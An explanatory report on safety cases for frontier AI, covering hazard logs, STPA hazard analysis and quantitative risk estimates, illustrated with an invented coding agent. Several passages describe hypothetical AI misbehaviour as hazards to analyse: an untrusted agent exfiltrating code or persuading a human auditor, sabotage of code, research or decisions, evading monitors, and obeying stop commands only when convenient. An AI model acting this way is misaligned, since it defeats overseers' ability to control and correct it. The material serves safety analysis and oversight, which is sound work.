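# The engineering records behind a frontier AI safety case: hazards, risk estimates, safety requirements and residual risk

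## What a safety case is and which records it rests on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways in Britain write safety cases, as do suppliers of military equipment, and a regulator or independent assessor then checks them for flaws. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been applying the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In the older industries, the argument rests on a set of working records. These include a description of the system, a list of what can go wrong with it, estimates of how likely and how bad each failure would be, and an account of the remaining risk. A reader can check the argument's logic without these records, but needs them to check whether its premises are true.

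Much of the current wording goes back to a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence standard, which *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) cites in its review of six British industries. A safety case is made of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system that is true or false, for instance that a faulty change cannot reach every server at once. Evidence is any observable fact that bears on a claim, such as a test result or an incident record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the small claims and why those together establish the large one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a case must state its objectives (what would count as safe enough) and its scope (the conditions under which the conclusion holds). It also places the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as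 unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A checklist of good practices or a folder of test results does not place that burden on the developer.

In an invented example with illustrative figures, a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks, to change the configuration of its cloud service. The agent submits 100,000 changes a year, or about 270 a day. The company fears an outage costing over $1 billion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026), which draws on an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case, uses the same threshold for severe harm. It cites two precedents for a faulty change causing large losses. On 19 July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at a cost the paper puts at $2 billion or more in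 the UK alone. In 2012, an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million, which would fall below the threshold.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, which engineers know as Guide 51. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Read strictly, this definition excludes lost business, which would probably account for much of the cost of a cloud outage. Writers on AI safety generally count economic loss as harm, and the coding agent example includes it too.

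A hazard is a potential source of harm. For software, it helps to narrow this to a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a faulty configuration that is live on the service. A hazardous event is the step from that state towards damage, such as when the servers running the configuration begin to fail. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. ISO/IEC split the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. If the company's engineers learn to undo a bad change within minutes, they can limit the harm, so the risk of a billion-dollar outage falls even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

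Under these definitions, safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. So nobody can call a system safe until someone has decided how much risk is tolerable. The guide advises against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective where it adds no information, because readers tend to take it as a promise that no risk exists.

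Engineers first identify the users, the intended use and the misuse they can reasonably foresee. They then list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, and reduce any risk that is too high, repeating the estimate and the reduction until every risk is low enough. ISO/IEC rank the means of reduction, with design changes first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. For the coding agent, removing its permission to edit settings that apply to the whole service would be a design change, an automated check on each change would be a guard, and a written warning to the engineers on duty would be information. The risk that remains after all these measures is the residual risk.

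### The chain of records

The documents have different names in different industries, but Barrett and colleagues find that they follow the same logic: define the system, identify what can go wrong, set a target for how safe the system must be, show that it meets the target, and quantify the remaining risk. Each record depends on the one before it.

For the coding agent, the chain of records begins with a system description, which defines the system's boundary: the model, the software that wraps it, the permissions it holds, the service it changes, and the people who review its work. Analysts examine how each part and connection could go wrong and record the hazards they find in the hazard log. This log is kept up to date and lists each hazard's causes, consequences, ratings, controls, owner and status. The risk estimate for each entry is an estimate of how often the hazard will arise and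 how much damage will follow.

Besides the risk estimate, the company needs a risk target, which is the highest frequency or probability at which it will accept a given harm. It has to set the target before it judges the controls, or it will be tempted to accept whatever they deliver. The safeguards must reduce the risk from the estimate to the target. How much proof of that reduction the company needs depends on the criticality class, a grade that reflects how bad a failure of the system or function would be. A function whose failure could kill someone needs much stricter evidence than one whose failure is a nuisance. The target and class together shape the safety requirements, which are testable statements of what the system or its operators must do to keep a hazard under control. For example, a requirement might be that every change goes to a small part of the service first and spreads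 only if that part keeps working.

Testers can record a pass or fail against a requirement of this kind. Engineers record which requirements address each hazard and which test checks each requirement, so that a hazard nobody has dealt with shows up as a missing link. This practice is called traceability. The tests measure how often each safeguard fails. Engineers then combine these failure rates to estimate the residual risk, often using a fault tree, a diagram that traces the unwanted event (here the outage) back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. A named person or body compares the estimate with the target and accepts or refuses the risk.

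The order is more logical than chronological. Engineers return to the hazard log when a test reveals a new way the system can fail, or when an incident occurs in service.

### From nuclear licensing to frontier AI

Safety cases developed in Britain, mostly after accidents. The nuclear industry was the first to use them, and *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Barrell (1992), then head of the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace-safety regulator, recalled that an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough in 1974 changed the British approach to major hazards on land. At sea, the turning point was the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which led to a public inquiry under Lord Cullen. Regulations made safety cases compulsory offshore in 1992 and put some of his main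 recommendations into law, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). In 1996 the Ministry of Defence made the safety case an essential part of buying defence systems, and it later extended the requirement through its internal standards for ships, land systems and aircraft.

These reforms moved away from prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator wrote detailed technical rules and the operator showed that it had followed them. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that it has met it. Sujan and colleagues report that Cullen thought a safety case should mainly assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator.

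Poor safety cases have been criticised for contributing to accidents by encouraging people to tick boxes, a practice known as "paper safety". The usual reference for this criticism is Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. The aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) gives the cause as leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that little empirical research shows that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe that they do.

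Two papers applied the idea to frontier AI in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defined a safety case as a rationale that a collection of AI models, other software and people is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a set period of deployment, with a probability below some threshold such as 0.1%. Its six-step procedure is modelled on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, an established method of examining how each part of a system could fail. The developer defines the system and the decision at stake, lists unacceptable outcomes, justifies the assumptions about the setting, divides the system into subsystems, assesses the risk from each subsystem alone, and then assesses the risk from their interactions.

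The most widely adopted part of the paper, though, is its list of four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument relies on the safeguards around the AI, and a trustworthiness argument relies on the AI consistently behaving well even though it could cause harm. A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers vouching for the system.

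Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI described how a safety case fits with the documents that developers already had. A safety framework is a company-wide policy, typically built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company's own rules call for stronger safeguards. A safety case concerns one system, and it must show that the company followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. They sketch a demanding objective, in which an event that kills 1,000 people or more has a probability below one in ten million per year.

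Safety cases were taken up quickly in frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) made them a research agenda in 2024, and its researchers later wrote templates for particular arguments, including an inability argument for cyberattacks and a control argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives this account and is critical of the result.

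### Whether AI took over the argument without the records

Papers on AI safety cases justify the method by pointing to its use in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues object that this record is a reason to expect success in AI only if developers also adopt the risk management behind it, and they think developers have largely left that out. In their own field, engineers identify hazards, reduce the risks, document what is left and build the argument on that work, from the start of development until the system goes out of use. As they read it, the AI literature mostly covers testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour just before deployment. They compare this with aircraft, where a new engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the tests before release are one step among many.

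This criticism is only partly fair to Clymer and colleagues. They write that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions", and they mention training only as something to which their framework could be adapted. But their six steps are recognisably a risk analysis that starts with a system definition. The criticism better fits the later work that developed one of the four arguments alone. It applies even less to Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to sketch the case while planning a training run, keep evidence as they go, and track indicators after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues' paper discusses such steps, if briefly.

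The weak point in the 2024 paper by Buhl and colleagues is a remark about costs. They write that safety cases presuppose a reasonably high standard of risk management, so they should add little expense for companies that already meet one. In older industries, established standards and regulations spell out much of what that involves. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no comparable body of standards from which to derive safety requirements, so the 2024 paper assumes a standard of risk management that is still in dispute.

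Buhl and colleagues argue that rudimentary safety cases are already feasible, because developers can make explicit the inability arguments that their frameworks and model documentation contain implicitly. Early objectives can be qualitative or use proxies such as capability thresholds, and can move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve. Waiting for a settled methodology would be self-defeating, they argue, because the field will develop one by writing safety cases. However, they say decision-makers should not rely on such cases until the methods are more robust.

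The two sides disagree less than the tone of the criticism suggests. Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative assessment, doubt that many of the quantitative methods will transfer to systems this unpredictable, and regard published evaluations and system cards as a start towards hazard logging. The two sides still disagree about where to begin, and the coding agent example suggests that the engineers have the stronger position. A developer who begins with an inability argument tests whether the agent can sabotage the service undetected, finds that it cannot, and concludes that it cannot cause a severe outage. Even if the finding is correct, an ordinary error in one of the 100,000 changes could still cause the outage, just as the CrowdStrike failure required no ill intent. A developer who begins with the hazard, a faulty configuration live on the service, has to write down every possible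 cause, of which sabotage is only one.

Buhl and colleagues list malfunction among the open questions for inability arguments. Better sabotage tests would not close this gap, because the argument never included malfunction as a cause.

The definition of catastrophe can also hide a hazard. Clymer and colleagues suggest billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues set the scale at hundreds of billions of dollars or tens of thousands of deaths, so an outage costing a little over $1 billion would fall far below it. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known hazard, such as a system pursuing a badly specified goal, counts as a hazard only when the expected damage is large enough. A hazard log lists the faulty configuration regardless of the expected damage and includes severity as one of its ratings.

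## Describing the system and finding its hazards

A safety case needs a system description so that everyone knows which system it covers. For a reactor or a braking system, the hardware makes that fairly obvious. The system is harder to define for a frontier model, because the same model can answer questions in a chat window or run commands on a company's servers, and those two uses have few hazards in common.

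*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines a safety case that lacked a clear description of the system and its setting. DeepMind claimed that "AI model X" could not cause severe harm in "deployment Y". The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the model plus the software that turns it into an agent, or the whole arrangement, including staff. DeepMind had not published how much the model could do without approval, which tools and internal systems it could reach, how many copies would run at once, or what would happen when a new version replaced it. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and a large cloud business.

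The company with the coding agent has to answer the same questions. In this illustrative case, one fixed version of a model runs inside the company and takes tasks only from the company's engineers. It can edit settings for single servers and for the whole service. If the company switches to a newer model, the description is out of date, and so is any analysis that relied on it.

### A system of eleven components

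Because DeepMind had published no model of its system, the reviewers built one. It has eleven components and covers a generic AI agent in everyday operation inside a company. The table lists the components with invented counterparts for the coding agent.

| Group | Component | In the coding agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Human governance | Developer who sets the task | Engineer who asks for a configuration change |
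| Human governance | Reviewer who approves the work | Second engineer who reads the change |
| Orchestration | Agent software, or scaffold | Program that splits the task into steps and calls the model |
| Orchestration | Prompt and context assembly | Instructions, current settings and service documents |
| Orchestration | Memory and state | Notes kept from earlier tasks |
| Inference | Language model core | The fixed model version |
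| Safety controls | Policy and access control | Rules on which settings the agent may edit |
| Safety controls | Safety monitors | Automated check on each change, alarms on error rates |
| Safety controls | Logging | Record of every command and change |
| Safety controls | Escalation and incident response | On-call engineer who can undo a change or cut off the agent |
| Tool execution | Tool gateway | Connection through which the agent submits changes |

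The system's components end at the tool gateway. The cloud service is part of the environment, which the reviewers want developers to model too. They also distinguish the human roles of setting the task, checking the output, and stepping in to stop the agent. If one engineer holds all three roles at night, the table will look complete even though nobody independent is checking the output.

A typical capability test gives the model a task and grades its output. The reviewers judge that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model core. They concede that this is understandable for an inability argument, but the rest of the system can supply part of the ability that the model lacks. DeepMind tested for situational awareness, meaning the model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. A model that shows little of this in a short test can gain much more in deployment, because the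 prompt describes the deployment, the memory carries facts from one task to the next, and the tools return details of the network. The agent software can also chain steps that look harmless individually.

Ordinary errors can also come from the system around the model. Suppose the coding agent's memory contains an outdated note that a group of servers is spare. The agent relies on the note, changes those servers and cuts off live traffic. Even a thorough test of the model alone would miss this error because the note is not part of the model.

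The reviewers worked from public information, so their model shows a plausible agent, which may differ from the one DeepMind runs. A list of parts cannot show how people find out that something is wrong or what they can do about it, so the reviewers recommend adding a second view that traces supervision, feedback and intervention.

### Starting from a few dangerous capabilities

Frontier developers mostly look for hazards by bringing experts together. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and forecasting exercises but describe no systematic method. Mylius relies on the published frameworks and on surveys of them, so companies may do more in private. The frameworks concentrate on a few capabilities that could do enormous damage, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.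 Staff work out how each capability could lead to a catastrophe and set a capability threshold for it.

This approach is quick, and it directs effort towards harms so large that waiting to learn from the first accident would be unacceptable. Mylius accepts that a developer who already knows which hazards matter most should work on preventing those before trying to cover every hazard.

But it leaves gaps that are hard to see. DeepMind's case used three threat models, in which the AI sabotages code, research or decisions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls them a useful starting point, but the reviewers found no structured record of causes, consequences and severity, and no argument that three threat models were enough. DeepMind's wider framework sets thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment. DeepMind researchers discuss mistakes elsewhere,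 but the framework has no category for them, so it would miss an ordinary error in a configuration file.

### Three methods from other industries

Safety engineers search a system for hazards step by step, using methods such as hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A team divides a process into steps, writes down what each step is supposed to do, and applies a fixed set of guide words to each step, such as "no", "more", "less", "early", "late" and "other than". In the coding agent's process, for example, one step sends each change to a small group of servers first. The word "more" prompts the team to ask what happens if the change reaches too many servers, and "early" prompts it to ask what happens if the change goes out before the automated check has finished.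 For each deviation that makes sense, the team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

FMEA starts from a list of parts. For each part, analysts write down how it can fail and what each failure would cause. For example, the automated check might not run or might pass a bad change, and either failure lets a faulty change through. It might also reject a good change, which only wastes an engineer's time.

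STPA grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents in complex systems come from inadequate control, often while every part is working as designed. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back, and look for ways each command could be unsafe.

| Method | What it takes in | What it produces | What it tends to miss |
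|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | A process divided into steps, each with a stated intention | Deviations from each intention, with causes and consequences | Steps nobody planned, and an agent that works against the design |
| FMEA | A list of parts and their functions | The ways each part can fail, with effects | Harm that arises when no part has failed |
| STPA | Unacceptable losses and a diagram of control and feedback | Unsafe commands, the scenarios behind them, and constraints | Anything left out of the diagram, and how likely each scenario is |

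In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered HAZOP and FMEA for AI agents but chose neither. They object that HAZOP assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent and does not deal with an adversary. That objection seems too sweeping for the coding agent, because releasing a configuration change is a well-defined process and HAZOP's guide words suit it. The objection applies better to the agent's own behaviour, since the agent plans its own steps and might, in the worst case, try to get round the controls.

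They object to FMEA because it examines failures of individual parts and is less suited to risks that arise from interactions between parts. Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent for shorter timeouts, and the agent shortens them. The automated check passes the file because the format is correct. A second engineer sees that the check has passed and approves the change. Under heavy traffic, the servers then cut off requests they would otherwise have completed, and the service collapses. The agent did what the engineer asked, the check worked as designed, and the reviewer followed the procedure. An experienced analyst might still list "check too narrow" as a failure of the check, but FMEA does little to prompt the idea.

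### Applying STPA to the coding agent

STPA has four stages, which Carlucci and colleagues set out in detail. The example below follows one path through them, with invented details.

Analysts first agree on the losses, which are outcomes that the people responsible for the system regard as unacceptable. The company's main loss is an outage costing more than $1 billion. The analysts then identify the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. The example used here is the hazard "a harmful configuration change is live", where "harmful" covers both honest mistakes and deliberate sabotage. Analysts assume the worst conditions, such as the busiest shopping day of the year with few engineers on duty, even though such a change might do little damage on a quiet night.

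The second stage is the control structure. The engineers control the agent by giving it tasks, approving or refusing its changes, and, if necessary, taking away its access. The agent controls the service by submitting changes. The on-call engineer also controls the service directly and can roll back a change, restoring the previous settings. Information flows back to the engineers, who see the agent's explanation of each change, the result of the automated check, and the service's error rates. Each controller acts on its own picture of what it controls, which STPA calls a process model. If an engineer believes that a setting applies to one data centre when it applies to all of them, they can review a change carefully and still make the wrong decision.

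At the third stage, analysts take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. Doing this for the on-call engineer's command to roll back a change gives four unsafe control actions:

- The engineer does not roll back a harmful change.
- The engineer rolls back a good change and so restores settings that no longer suit the service.
- The engineer rolls back a harmful change too late, after it has spread to every server.
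- The engineer stops the rollback too soon, leaving some servers on the harmful settings.

The fourth stage explains how an unsafe control action could happen and how a correct command could still fail. In the late rollback example, the engineer might see the problem at once but have to wait for a manager's permission. The engineer might also notice the problem late because the dashboard averages error rates over the whole service, so a failure in one part barely shows. A command sent in time might never take effect because the rollback tool runs on the servers that have just gone down. Or the command might restore the old settings but leave crashed servers down until someone restarts them by hand. The first of these loss scenarios is caused by a rule about permission and can happen when nothing in the rollback system is broken.

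The analysis also produces constraints, which are conditions the system must meet. Analysts get the first ones by inverting the hazard, so that "a harmful configuration change is live" becomes "no harmful configuration change may go live". If that constraint is violated, a second one requires the company to detect and reverse the change before it spreads beyond the first group of servers. A third covers recovery once an outage has begun. The loss scenarios add more specific constraints, such as requiring the rollback tool to work even when the service is down. None of these constraints yet contains a time limit or a failure rate, so engineers still have to turn them into testable requirements.

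The company records the results in its hazard log. A full row for this hazard might look like this:

| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Number | H-01 |
| Hazard | A harmful configuration change is live |
| Possible loss | Outage costing more than $1 billion |
| Causes | Agent misreads the task; agent relies on outdated memory; engineer gives a wrong instruction; check tests only the format; reviewer approves on the strength of the check; agent sabotages the service |
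| Consequences | Servers fail or refuse requests; customers lose service; the failure spreads to systems that depend on it |
| Severity | Highest grade |
| Exposure | 100,000 changes a year, about 270 a day |
| Likelihood | Not yet estimated |
| Chance of limiting the harm | Uncertain, because the rollback tool may go down with the service |
| Existing controls | Automated check; review by a second engineer; release to a small group of servers first; alarms and rollback |
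| Constraints | Keep harmful changes off the service; detect and reverse any that get through before they spread; restore service without relying on failed servers |
| Owner | Head of service reliability |
| Status | Open: rollback tool not yet independent of the service |

The row gives the company something to do: the status entry identifies an unfinished piece of work, and the owner has to finish it.

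The company could start this analysis before the agent exists. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a new model architecture that performs better but whose written reasoning is harder to follow. An STPA diagram would show that this choice weakens the feedback from the agent to the people supervising it, and analysts could object while the design was still easy to change.

### What STPA has found in frontier AI

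Mylius tried STPA on a control argument that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had sketched earlier in 2025. In the scenario, an AI company uses an agent it does not trust to run experiments on sensitive code. A weaker model that the company trusts, a second copy of the agent, and human auditors check the agent's work. The threat is that the agent sends the code outside the company. Mylius put the company's teams and software into one control structure and identified six losses and a longer list of hazards. He then traced one loss and one hazard to four unsafe control actions, with a loss scenario for each.

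The scenarios involved causes that the sketch had not spelled out. In one, a command to wipe the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing confirms whether the wipe worked. In another, security staff detect an attempted theft but lack the authority to shut the agent down while managers want the research finished. In a third, the agent persuades a human auditor to pass suspicious work. This requires both a channel through which the agent can influence the auditor and an auditor who is open to persuasion, so the company can intervene at either point.

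The findings are useful, but the comparison behind them is weak. The sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, so almost any careful second look would have added something. Mylius chose the four unsafe control actions to illustrate a range of causes, and he says that other systematic methods might have found the same ones. Nobody applied HAZOP or FMEA to the same scenario for the same number of hours.

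The best evidence he cites on how much work STPA takes is a pilot study that Google published on the reliability of its own services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects, and Google says that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The setting is similar to the coding agent's, although the judgement about the incidents is Google's own and was made with hindsight.

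Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried to make STPA easier to use for systems that contain AI. They took a simple control loop, with a human in charge of a process that includes an AI, and asked at each point which features of AI could cause people to lose control. From this they produced a table of prompts for the later stages of an STPA, similar in purpose to HAZOP's guide words but chosen with AI in mind. One prompt concerns an AI with goals other than those its designers intended, which obeys a stop command only when stopping does not interfere with those goals. Others concern the gap in speed between the AI and its human controller, or a service so valuable that its owners hesitate to interrupt it.

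The paper demonstrates the table on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. The demonstration covers only the operating phase and leaves out interactions between several agents, AI systems that modify themselves, and the layers of management and regulation above the human controller. The paper's simple loop fits the coding agent fairly well, but it would not fit a company with dozens of agents changing the same service, because individually harmless changes could combine to cause harm.

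The study by Carlucci and colleagues is the most similar to the example in this report. They studied a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company, which they reconstructed from developers' public documents, enacted law and recent research. Their STPA had six losses, eight hazards and three controllers: the software engineer, the safety and security team, and the agent. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and used a second instance of the model to group them into 35 general patterns.

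Delay was a recurring cause, and one of the eight hazards is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in. In the public documents, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. If the coding agent in the example spread its 270 daily changes evenly, it would submit one roughly every five minutes. Even with a perfectly accurate monitor, five or six more changes would go in before anyone looked at the first.

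They also used two related methods. The first is for finding gaps in the plan for running a system, and they applied it to the published safety frameworks and related documents. These documents name an executive who can authorise a model's temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to pause or restrict its use. The companies may well have such a person, but an outsider cannot confirm it. The second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard without any single failure. It revealed four patterns, two of which apply directly to the coding agent. A new model version can change the agent's behaviour overnight while its monitors remain tuned to the old version. The agent also submits an explanation with each code change, so the reviewer tends to check whether the change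 matches the explanation, even though the explanation may be wrong.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their analysis. They relied on public documents, which describe how companies intend to work and may not match actual practice, and they did not confirm that any of the hazards occur. Other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank the hazards, because they had no operating data for judging severity or frequency, and an invented ranking would have looked more reliable than it was.

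The three studies are also not independent tests. Sean Fillingham worked on both loss-of-control studies and the external review of DeepMind's case, and Mylius helped with both loss-of-control studies. Together, the three studies show that STPA can be applied to frontier AI and that it draws attention to organisational causes that tests of a model cannot reveal. They do not show that STPA finds more than another systematic method would, and their researchers had no access to a developer's internal records.

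### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA is slow because analysts must ask the same set of questions about every command. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that gives much of this work to language models. A model first proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates one slot for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill every slot with either an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies, so it cannot skip a question.

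They ran the tool with models from five vendors on an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o produced the fewest unsafe control actions, an average of 45 per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Repeating the runs with different random seeds changed the totals only slightly for most models, so the differences came mainly from the choice of model.

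A longer list of hazards is not necessarily better, because it may divide the same hazards more finely rather than add real ones that a shorter list missed. To compare coverage, Tetteh and colleagues searched each analysis for keywords linked to a fixed set of themes, and the longest analyses also touched on the most themes. But a keyword search can show only that an analysis mentions a subject, not whether the hazard is real or the reasoning sound.

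The tool also analysed itself, and a keyword score counted how many of 21 principles of good analysis and eight principles for governing such tools, such as logging every call to the model, appeared in its output. With the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the output matched 18 of the 21 and all eight. With the weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it matched 12 and three. Both pairs had all the principles in their instructions, so the matches look less like independent discovery. But in a separate run without those instructions, the weaker pair matched six of the eight governance principles, up from three. The paper concludes that the keyword score does not measure how well the instructions work. It also reports that an earlier result pointing the other way disappeared when the experiment was repeated under tighter conditions.

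The company with the coding agent could reasonably use a tool like this to draft its hazard log. Engineers who know the service would still need to check the control structure before the software expands it into hundreds of slots. The model might leave out the on-call engineer, and every later step would then leave out the rollback command too. The engineers would also need to read the entries marked as not applicable, because the tool used that label for eight slots where one vendor's model had returned incomplete answers.

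### Whether the list can ever be complete

An obvious objection to all of these methods is that nobody can list every hazard of a general-purpose system. Engineers can list what a valve does, but a model that writes code, searches documents and plans its own work can do things that nobody has thought of. A long hazard log might even make matters worse by giving managers unjustified confidence.

The first half of this is correct, and people who use STPA agree. Barrett and colleagues write that they know of no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, that is guaranteed to find every hazard. The usual reply is that a systematic method at least lets other people see where the analysts looked. Mylius makes this argument against relying on workshops, because without a method it is hard to verify what the experts covered.

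The analysis by Carlucci and colleagues shows how such a check works. They list seven commands and consider four types of unsafe action for each, and they acknowledge that this covers only part of what a full analysis would produce. Nine of the 28 cells are blank, including the whole column for commands that stop too soon or last too long. The timing cell is also blank in the row where the safety team replaces a harmful output with one from a trusted model, although doing this after someone has already used the harmful output would plainly be unsafe. A reader with no inside knowledge can find this missing entry in a few minutes, which would be much harder with three threat models written as narrative. The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues requires a reason for every empty cell, so it would have alerted Carlucci and colleagues to the gap too.

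The reply has a limit, though, because the cells depend on the control structure. If analysts forget a controller, such as the supplier who updates the model, its commands never appear and there is no blank cell to notice. A row can also be too broad. One of the seven commands is for the agent to execute shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. That row covers almost anything a computer can do, so filling in all four of its cells would not make the analysis complete in any useful sense.

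The system description helps here. If the coding agent can submit changes only to a fixed list of settings, through one gateway, its engineers can go through everything it can change, which would be impossible if it also had unrestricted shell access. Removing that access reduces the risk and makes the remaining hazards easier to find. The company's safety case covers only this agent on this service, so it can leave the model's other possible uses to other safety cases. A frontier developer whose agents work across its whole codebase can't narrow the problem nearly as much.

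A safeguard can also work against causes the engineers haven't identified, provided that the hazard itself is on the list. The log lists six causes of a harmful configuration change, and there are countless others. Releasing each change to a small group of servers first can contain a harmful one whatever its cause, as long as the damage shows up there before the change spreads. A harmful setting that stays dormant until the whole service is running it would get past that control, so the engineers still need to look for causes that defeat their safeguards, some of which they will find only when an incident occurs.

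## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is

In the company's hazard log, the entry for a harmful configuration change has the highest severity grade, but its likelihood is marked "not yet estimated". Without that estimate, nobody can say how much the safeguards must reduce the risk. To produce it, engineers build a risk model, which traces the path from the hazard to the harm and assigns a number to each step. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the dispute is about where the numbers come from.

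### Cutting a scenario into steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the product of three terms. These are how often something sets off a sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the harm that follows. The middle term breaks down into one probability per step:

expected harm per year = starting events per year × P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × average loss

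Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For the coding agent, analysts need the probability that the reviewer approves a dangerous change that has passed the automated check. A pass reassures the reviewer, so this probability is likely to be higher than the reviewer's usual rate of missed faults. Analysts would understate the risk if they measured the check and the reviewer separately and multiplied the results.

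An event tree is a diagram of the same sequence. It starts with an initiating event, here the submission of a dangerous change, and splits at each safeguard. The automated check stops the change or passes it, and the reviewer refuses or approves it. The fault then shows up on the first small group of servers or stays hidden, and the on-call engineer rolls the change back in time or fails to. Each path ends in an outcome, from a few wasted minutes to the full outage, and multiplying the probabilities of the branches along the path gives the probability of that outcome. Event trees became prominent through the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

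The loss at the end of a path also varies with conditions such as traffic, so analysts describe it as a distribution, which gives the probability of each size of loss. The average can mislead. A 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion has the same expected annual loss as losing $10 million every year, but only the first could ruin a company, so many decision-makers want to know the probability that the loss exceeds some amount. The company with the coding agent has already set this amount at $1 billion and must now estimate how often a change could cause an outage that expensive.

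### One dangerous change a year

Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the agent's 100,000 changes a year has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying a fault that could cause the outage. That gives an average of one dangerous change a year before any safeguard acts. Outages should be less frequent than that, because each safeguard has a chance to stop the change.

The company can count its changes almost exactly, but it can only roughly estimate the chance of a fault. If the true chance could be ten times higher or lower than its estimate, the expected number of dangerous changes ranges from 0.1 a year (one a decade) to 10 a year (nearly one a month).

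Its own records can narrow that range, though slowly. If dangerous faults occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year without any is e^−λ, where λ is the expected number per year.

| Expected dangerous changes | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 90% |
| 1 a year | 37% |
| 10 a year | Less than 1 in 20,000 |

A clean year therefore almost rules out the top of the range but does little to distinguish the middle from the bottom. A year counts as clean only if the agent submitted no dangerous change, not even one that the safeguards caught, so engineers would have to examine each fault that the check or the reviewer stopped and judge whether it could have brought down the whole service.

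Testing before release is no quicker. To be 95% confident that the chance of a dangerous fault is below 1 in 100,000 per change, the company would need to test about 300,000 realistic changes, or three years of the agent's work, and find no dangerous faults.

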